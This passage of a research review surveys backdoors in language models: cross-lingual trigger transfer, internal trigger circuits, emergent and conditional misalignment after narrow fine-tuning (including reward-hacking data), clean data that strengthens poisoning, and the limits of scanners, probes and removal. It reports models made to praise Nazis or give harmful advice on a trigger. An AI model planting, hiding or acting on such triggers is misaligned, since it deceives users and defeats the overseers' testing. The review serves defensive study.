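The extra poison did a lot of damage without making the attack more successful. The overall poisoning rate also understates the risk to the poisoned language. By the bound derived earlier, poisoning at rate r adds at most r ÷ (1 − r) to the clean error. The overall rate of 4.2% gives a limit of 4.4 points, but the rate within the poisoned language is 25%, which gives a limit of 33 points.

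Some of the other accuracy figures lack a reliable baseline. The clean Gemma model scored 64.8% on English, while Gemma models poisoned in Spanish, German or Hindi scored about 86%. Poisoning in another language is unlikely to raise English accuracy by 21 points, so the clean model was probably trained differently or less successfully.

### Translated triggers

*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest transfer. Its trigger is a short sentence, "I like this topic.", which the team translated into the language of each test. They tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instructions in each of 12 languages, and poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, or 1.7% of the total.

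When the trigger made the model output a fixed hateful sentence in English, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in the poisoned language. When only one language was poisoned, the backdoor transferred unevenly to the others. For example, poisoning only the Chinese training data gave success rates above 50% in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese raised the average success rate across all 12 languages to 71.3%, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese.

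The trigger's average success rate can hide large differences between languages. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, the mean was 61.6% and the standard deviation across languages was 43.9 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for rates between 0% and 100% with that mean, so the trigger must have worked nearly always in some languages and almost never in others.

Poisoning a second language may help the trigger carry over for the same reason as poisoning more tasks, since a rule that covers two languages is less tied to either. But adding the second language also doubled the amount of poisoned data. Splitting the original amount between the two languages would separate these explanations.

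Transfer also depended on the behaviour the attacker chose. Refusals in English carried over better than refusals in the user's language, which require the model to produce a different text each time. He et al. report the weakest transfer to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and suggest this is because BLOOM's pretraining data lacked these languages. That probably contributes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russian was among the languages above 98% when Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned.

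The team then poisoned two OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service to make them refuse requests in the user's language. Poisoning GPT-4o in French gave an average success rate of 99.5% across 12 languages, and poisoning it in Chinese gave 99.7%. Poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo in Chinese gave an average of 88.7%.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of poison does not explain why Beniwal and colleagues often found less transfer than He and colleagues did in BLOOM. Beniwal and colleagues poisoned 2.5% to 4.2% of their training data, against 1.7% for BLOOM with one poisoned language and about 3.3% with two. A high poisoning rate may have contributed to the near-perfect transfer in GPT-4o, since the OpenAI models were tuned on a single language with 20% of the examples poisoned. Differences between the tasks may explain more of the gap between the two studies. He and colleagues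 poisoned many kinds of instructions, and a model can respond to any of them by refusing or printing a set sentence. The same kind of task diversity made Wan and colleagues' backdoor spread. Beniwal and colleagues trained on a single classification task with separate examples in each language, which makes it easier for a model to tie the trigger to one language.

The form of the trigger could have the opposite effect. "Google" and "cf" are the same string in every language, so a backdoor that responds only to that string could transfer. A translated sentence can activate the backdoor only through its meaning or another property that survives translation, such as its position. The sentence always comes at the end of the instruction and has little to do with it, so the models might be responding to any unrelated closing remark. Adding different remarks to the same instructions would test this.

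He and colleagues also used triggers without this weakness. When the trigger was the name "Obama" or the topic of sports, the backdoor in the OpenAI models still worked almost perfectly across languages. A topic has no fixed wording or position, so at least in those models the backdoor seems to respond to meaning. In the translation study, the Tamil triggers did not carry over to English words with the same meaning. That system had learned to pair particular words, which may make it less likely to connect the trigger with a general idea.

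He and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this kind of transfer. The comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o supports this, since both had the same training data. The comparison with BLOOM does not isolate capability, because BLOOM's tuning data included clean examples in 11 other languages, while the OpenAI models received only the poisoned language. Such examples may help a model keep its behaviour in those languages separate. Tuning GPT-4o on all 12 languages, with one poisoned, would be a fairer comparison.

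### How a trigger's signal travels through a model

Gaperon is a family of open English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version.

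Their main method is activation patching. They run the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger replaced by noise, then repeat the second run with one internal value copied from the first. If the copied value carries the trigger's signal, the output moves back towards French:

Recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (triggered − corrupted)

Each term is the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English words. For example, if this difference is 5 with the trigger, −1 with noise and 2 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost to noise, so recovery is 50%.

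The signal passes through three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads, the components that move information between words, collect the trigger's parts at its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. In the middle layers, the signal stays at that position. Classifiers trained to tell French from English in the model's internal values read it as English for much of the way. But corrupting the position at any layer stops the switch to French.
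3. In the last layer, a block of the network turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's ordinary representation of French, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the three stages. In layers 16 to 29, they could not find a stable direction for French, so they had no definite direction to compare the signal with. The results support the narrower finding that these classifiers fail to detect the signal.

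A companion study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), looked for overlap between trigger processing and ordinary language processing. It ranked the attention heads that matter most for the trigger and those that matter most when a French or German text continues naturally. It then compared the top ten in each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Across three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

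Shared heads don't prove that the trigger depends on them. Disabling the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

These findings make it plausible that a trigger would carry over. The model detects the trigger in its early layers, and the signal then acts through components the model also uses for ordinary French. Neither step obviously depends on the task. The shared components may also explain why transfer is weak in languages a model handles poorly. Kulumba and colleagues could not get consistent results for the German trigger, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data.

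But both studies measured only how the model continues ordinary English passages, so they provide no evidence about other tasks. They also cover only one kind of backdoor, which makes the model switch languages. A backdoor that changes a sentiment label may use different components. To test another task directly, researchers could give Gaperon the French trigger along with a request to translate an English sentence into Spanish. If it answered in French, the same patching method could show whether the trigger had worked through the same components.

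## Can a trigger learned on one narrow task change a model's behaviour in general?

A trigger can change a language model's answers on many subjects, even if the poisoned examples covered only one. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice with a trigger, for instance, also gave harmful answers to questions about boredom or ruling the world when the trigger was present. How often this happens depends on the model, the questions and how the answers are graded.

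### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They call this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated questions emergent misalignment. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Chua and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in *Thought Crime* (2025).

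Betley, Tan and colleagues used two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the standard test, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect.

A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it is) and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned.

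Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The training data had no deliberate trigger, but the coding context partly worked like one.

### Harmful training data with a trigger

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Every training request ended with a deliberate trigger, an instruction to put the answer between two tags, and the data contained no clean examples. This table gives the rates of misaligned answers to eight general questions, first without and then with the tag instruction.

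| Model | Medicine | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0%, 22.8% | 16.3%, 40.0% | 2.5%, 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2%, 13.0% | 13.8%, 21.3% | 1.3%, 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0%, 12.2% | 6.3%, 32.5% | 2.5%, 26.3% |

Models trained on the medical advice without a trigger gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Adding the trigger to the training data therefore hid almost all the misalignment from an ordinary test.

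The finance models misbehaved more often without the trigger. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the standard questions, about how to make money quickly, is close to the training topic.

Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, because reworded versions of the instruction still produced misaligned answers 10.0% to 11.2% of the time. But the reworded versions contained the same two tags, so the models could have been responding to those. In a separate test, the training trigger, an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and a version with "quacks" did so 23.8% of the time. All the rates in this test are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per condition. The gap would then be five answers, which is well within chance.

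The poisoned examples need not be harmful either. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The prompts for those 90 answers shared a formatting instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with the instruction, 31% of answers to a question about the model's name included "Hitler", and 11% of answers to the general questions were misaligned. They found nothing unusual without the instruction.

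This kind of spread differs from label collapse in classifiers, where the trigger pushes nearly all texts into one category that may have no clear link to the attacker's aim. When the behaviour spreads, the answers vary by question but share a recognisable character. A tester has to judge what the answers mean, because counting labels cannot detect this shared character.

### Conditional misalignment

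Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for broad misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. They studied it by applying methods that developers might use to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
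| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Code-like answer format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Code-like answer format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Code-like answer format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | Mention of a class | – | 0.3% |

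Mixing ordinary chats into the training data almost eliminated misalignment in the standard test, but the rate stayed high when the cue was present. Training on ordinary chats afterwards worked much better, leaving 0.41% of answers misaligned. That is about 10 answers in 2,400, so it is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

A trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the team changed the setting of a question about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

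Inoculation prompting gave the most unpredictable cues. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction. For the Hitler data, the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without this instruction, but almost always did with it. Some also did so when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

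The effect on general questions was much smaller. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the added instruction and 13% of the time with it. Models trained without inoculation did so 11% of the time. A tester who asked only for the model's name would have greatly overestimated the change in its other answers.

To check that the cues themselves were harmless, the team gave several test prompts to the original GPT-4.1 and to a version trained on secure code. Prompts asking for honesty or truthfulness did not make either model misaligned, but they did affect models trained on insecure code with inoculation. Many studies of spread lack this clean-model control.

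### When clean examples create the backdoor

In these experiments, the poisoned examples were harmful enough to affect the model on their own, and the clean examples mostly limited where the effect appeared. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) instead reports cases in which poisoned examples had little effect until clean ones were added.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to the trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users who gave a different name or none.

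The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. A copy trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the poisoned lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German for 72.0% of prompts containing "Michael" and 0% of prompts containing other names.

Longer training does not explain the increase. The same poisoned lists had no effect when the team trained on them for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

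The team found the same pattern in three settings that don't involve subliminal learning:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples answer Michael's requests with bird names from 1838 that are no longer in use. The clean examples give other users names from the same book that are still current. The trait is answering like someone from the 19th century.
- **Reward hacking.** The poisoned examples exploit a stated grading rule, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. Their system prompt, which tells the model that only passing the grader matters, is the trigger. The trait is giving misaligned answers to general questions.
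- **Handwritten digits.** The poisoned images show the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The trait is classifying the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the team never poisoned those digits.

| Setting | Poisoned examples only, with trigger | Mixture, with trigger | Mixture, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
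| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

For reward hacking, every training set had 970 examples. The mixture contained 194 poisoned examples, a fifth as many as the fully poisoned set, but led to misaligned answers more than twice as often. A model trained only on clean examples gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of the triggered prompts, so poisoning added about 10 percentage points.

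The bird-name rates are probably too high. A person checked 220 answers that the automatic judge had labelled as 19th-century, all from one set of models, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. If the same share applied here, the 71.9% rate would fall to about 40%, still far above the 8.1% for poisoned examples alone.

The clean examples generally had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, which is no higher than with poisoned examples alone. The trigger was also necessary. When the team removed the names from the number-list prompts, German answers disappeared in all nine configurations tested.

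The effect also depended on having enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German at about 500 poisoned lists. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. In a repeat, the rate was 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were poisoned, so the best proportion is uncertain.

### How clean examples identify the trigger

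Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Every poisoned example contains both the task (say, continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. The model can therefore attribute the trait to either. Let t be the part it attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, and setting the full trait to 1, training minimizes:

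Loss = nₚ(1 − t − g)² + q × n꜀ × t² + a × t² + c × g²

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a whole task is a much stronger feature than a single name.

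At the minimum, small changes in t or g no longer reduce the loss, so:

(a + q × n꜀) × t = c × g = nₚ × (1 − t − g)

Solving for g gives:

g = 1 ÷ [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

An ordinary question contains no number-list task, so g alone determines how strongly the trigger affects the answer. These are the results for 5,000 poisoned examples with the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500:

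| Clean examples | Match with poisoned task, q | Attributed to task, t | Attributed to trigger, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without clean examples, the model links the trait almost entirely to the task, and the trait disappears in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task as the cause, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead. Unrelated clean examples do not rule out the task.

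In the digit experiment, a network trained without clean versions of the digits 0 to 4 classified 83.5% of those digits as 7 even when they had no patch. It had mostly linked the label 7 to the digits themselves. Adding clean versions removed that link and made the patch affect other digits too.

Measurements inside two of the Qwen3-8B models also fit the explanation. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, the internal values shifted slightly towards those for German, regardless of the name in the prompt. In the model trained on the mixture, they shifted about six times as far for "Michael" and hardly at all for other names.

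The regression does not explain two of the experimental results. With these constants, g cannot exceed about 0.03 without clean examples, however many poisoned ones there are. But Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, answered "Michael" in German every time after training on 200,000 poisoned lists alone. The regression also has no training batches, so it cannot explain why a small amount of poison had less effect when there was so much clean data that many batches contained no poison.

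The effect also doesn't occur with every dataset. When Clarke and colleagues trained on risky financial advice with an inoculation prompt as the trigger, 200 or more poisoned examples were enough to make at least 44% of triggered answers misaligned without any clean data. Saxena's models didn't need clean examples either. This may be because openly harmful advice teaches the trait much more directly than number lists or minor tricks with a grading rule.

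### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, bad advice is evidence about the kind of character the model should imitate, and the model uses that character for every subject. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

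To test this, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's internal values defined a small set of directions associated with the speaker's character. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the character directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

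This supports the inference account, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which may be the only reason the broad misalignment disappeared. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) similarly reports that two common ways of restricting fine-tuning reduced the spread of a trait mostly by reducing how well the model learned it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. Clean data can correct the general tendencies but leave the contextual ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) may explain when a contextual tendency spreads. Its experiments brought a model's internal representation of its character under one prompt closer to its default character. After this change, training under that prompt had a broader effect on behaviour under other prompts. Harmful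 behaviour might therefore be least likely to spread beyond prompts with the trigger when the trigger evokes a character far from the model's default.

### How reliable are the rates?

The choice of questions changes the results. Nadaf notes that the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

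Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They compared the eight standard questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behaviour, they measured the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

Shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

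A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The rate on the standard questions correlated well (0.84) with the average shift, but often didn't reflect which behaviours had changed. On average across the models, one insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A tester who used only those questions could wrongly conclude that a trigger had no effect on general behaviour.

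Automated grading adds error. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a model judge against people on 320 answers. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 98.9% of the others, which gives:

Measured rate = 0.851 × true rate + 0.011 × (1 − true rate)

A model with no misaligned answers would score 1.1%, and one with a true rate of 20% would score 17.9%. A judge of this quality could not reliably confirm a rate below 1%, but its errors could not explain the larger gaps that Saxena and Dubiński and colleagues found. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the trigger, the measured gap is about a sixth smaller than the true gap. A trigger that changes the format of the answers might change the error rates too.

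The score cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned seems to affect the size of an effect more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) regraded 509,453 scored answers with cutoffs from 20 to 40, and the direction of change stayed the same in more than 96% of comparisons. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which using a different judge or cutoff substantially changed the misalignment rate for identical answers.

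Models also differ greatly in susceptibility. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's shift may be small because the fine-tuning method left part of the model's unusual design unchanged. Ministral's may partly reflect lost ability, since its capability scores fell by 6.7 points. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

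The original control, which trains on the same insecure code but gives it an educational purpose, does not work in every model. In Nadaf's tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. Betley, Tan and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o.

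## Can side effects reveal a backdoor?

Side effects can reveal a backdoor if its trigger is a common word and the tester groups the model's errors by word, but they will probably not reveal one with a rare trigger. Drops in performance without the trigger are weak evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning causes similar drops. Tools that search the model for traces of a backdoor have done better, but their false-alarm rates are uncertain.

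### What a user can measure

A user or auditor usually has neither the trigger nor a clean twin (a model trained identically but without the poison), and may not know which task the attacker targeted. This limits what they can learn from each of the four test conditions.

| Test condition | What the user can measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target task, trigger absent | Accuracy, against a published score or a similar model | A large loss, whatever its cause |
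| Other tasks, trigger absent | Scores, against the public original if there is one | Damage from fine-tuning, with or without poison |
| Target task, trigger present | Only inputs that contain the trigger by chance | Wrong answers that share a word or phrase |
| Other tasks, trigger present | Only inputs that contain the trigger by chance | The same pattern, on more kinds of input |

How much a test result should change the user's mind depends on how often clean models produce it too:

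Odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × (share of backdoored models with this result ÷ share of clean models with this result)

Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 is backdoored, and translation quality drops sharply in 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. Seeing the drop raises the probability of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the unpoisoned model lost more ability than the poisoned one, so a loss there would have been weak evidence against a backdoor.

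### The odds of meeting the trigger

If a trigger appears in a share f of all inputs, a test with n independent inputs contains it n × f times on average. The chance of meeting it at all is:

Chance of at least one appearance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Trigger appears in | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
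| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger at least once, a tester needs about 3 ÷ f inputs, where f is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. That is 300 inputs for a word found in 1% of inputs and 3 million for a string found once in a million. A test set of 1,000 inputs would contain the word about 10 times, but even 10,000 inputs would have only about a 1% chance of containing the string.

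Many attackers choose rare triggers so that the backdoor doesn't go off by accident. But Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who wants to spread propaganda may prefer the name of a celebrity or brand. Such a trigger works on text that ordinary people write, so they can also run into its side effects.

Even a common trigger is easy to overlook, because one that appears in 1% of inputs can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. To find one, the tester has to count the errors for each word separately, and how well this works depends on the number of labels.

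Suppose a classifier normally gets 10% of inputs wrong, and a trigger that appears in 10 texts makes it give them all the same label. With 14 equally common labels, about nine of the 10 answers will be wrong. A harmless word that also appears in 10 texts would have nine or more errors about once in 110 million cases, so a search through 50,000 such words would almost never flag one. With two labels, only about five of the trigger's 10 answers will be wrong, since the other five texts belong to that label anyway. A harmless word has a 0.16% chance of five or more errors, so the same search would flag about 80 of them. Real errors also cluster around difficult subjects, which would add false alarms.

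The tester can check a suspicious word by adding it, and then similar words, to other inputs. If "Trump" makes a model label encyclopedia articles "Animal" and the names of other politicians don't, the label probably isn't explained by the ordinary meaning of a politician's name. This comparison needs only one model, so it partly makes up for not having an unpoisoned version of the model to compare against.

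False triggers also improve the tester's chances:

Expected activations = n × sum of (frequency of each phrase × how often it activates the backdoor)

In Yang and colleagues' film-review backdoor, a fragment of the trigger sentence that mentions friends worked on 94% of reviews. Suppose the full sentence appears once in a million reviews and the fragment once in 2,000. In 10,000 reviews, the full sentence would then activate the backdoor 0.01 times on average, and the fragment about 4.7 times.

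Chat models can have false triggers too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 with substitutes for the original trigger words, and these also produced harmful responses. The researchers designed the substitutes for each attack, so the result doesn't show how often a random word would work.

### Tampering that benchmarks missed

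Benchmarks can miss data poisoning even when its effects appear without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

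In an older demonstration, PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to a public model library. On a benchmark for detecting toxic text, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

In both cases, a tester could have exposed the tampering by asking an ordinary question on the right subject, but the benchmarks contained too few such questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester needs both the right subject and the trigger.

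### Recovering the trigger

Conventional malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor instead lies in the model's weights, which contain no code to find.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for traces of the poisoned data. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorized text and searches the output for recurring strings. It then tests each string as a possible trigger by looking for unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and attention.

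Lyu's measurements on BERT show why a scanner needs candidate triggers before it can use attention to detect a backdoor. In the top 1% of attention heads, trigger words received an average weight of 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones. But the backdoored models concentrated their attention this way only when the trigger was present.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner outperformed two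 earlier methods, one of which requires knowing the attacker's chosen behaviour in advance.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 21%. The false-alarm rate matters because most downloaded models are presumably clean. The table shows what would happen if someone scanned 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, with a scanner that caught 87.8% of the backdoored ones.

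| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 1% | About 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 10% | About 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, an auditor would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. But a false alarm is easier to rule out when the auditor has a reconstructed trigger, since they can try it and see whether the model misbehaves.

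The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that wasn't obsessive enough to activate it. If one text in 512 is typical, a tester needs about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such hint. However, the scanner is designed mainly for fixed strings, and this trigger is a manner of writing, so the result shows a limit of the approach more than a failure at its intended job.

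Triggers defined by meaning have also been difficult for other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger, such as the year being 2028, from a known harmful behaviour. They looked for changes to the model's internal values that produced the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

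Other methods look for signs that a trigger is active. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. The researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. They chose these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, which an auditor usually can't do.

An auditor could instead monitor the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. These probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, and some were trained without any information about the trigger. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Even so, if a trigger is rare, appearing once in a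 million inputs, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real activation.

### What removal costs

A user can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Kandpal and colleagues tried this by training a backdoored GPT-Neo 2.7B further on ordinary text. Each of the last three rows shows the result for a different collection of text.

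| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| After OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| After BooksCorpus (e-books) | 6% | 87% |
| After Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 37% | 73% |

With OpenWebText, 500 steps were enough, compared with 400,000 steps of pretraining. The number needed did not depend on how long the attacker had trained the backdoor. Training on web pages or books lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 7 points, but the model was still more accurate than before the attacker's fine-tuning.

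Kandpal and colleagues describe the results as similar across the three collections, but Wikitext-103 did much worse, leaving the backdoor working more than a third of the time and reducing accuracy to 10 points below the original model's. A user without the trigger could measure only the accuracy, so they would see it drop to 73% but couldn't tell that the backdoor had partly survived. The study also doesn't report translation or other auxiliary scores after removal, so the full side effects of removal are unknown.

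People who can use a model only through an online service can't retrain it. Kandpal and colleagues found that such users could weaken the backdoor if they knew the trigger, by adding it to the solved examples in the prompt and keeping the correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested a removal method called RECIPE on a model with a news-topic backdoor. It almost eliminated the trigger's effect on three other tasks:

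| User's task | KL divergence before removal | KL divergence after removal |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.604 | 0.003 |
| MGB (gender labels) | 0.975 | 0.097 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1.057 | 0.061 |

However, the model's clean accuracy on news topics fell from 92.07% to 26.53%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common topics. A model that has stopped using its input gives the same labels with and without the trigger, so a low KL divergence after such a loss doesn't show that the method targeted the backdoor. The loss might be smaller after retraining the output layer, if the method changed the model's representations too much for the old layer to fit them. Accuracy on the three user tasks would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report only the KL divergence.

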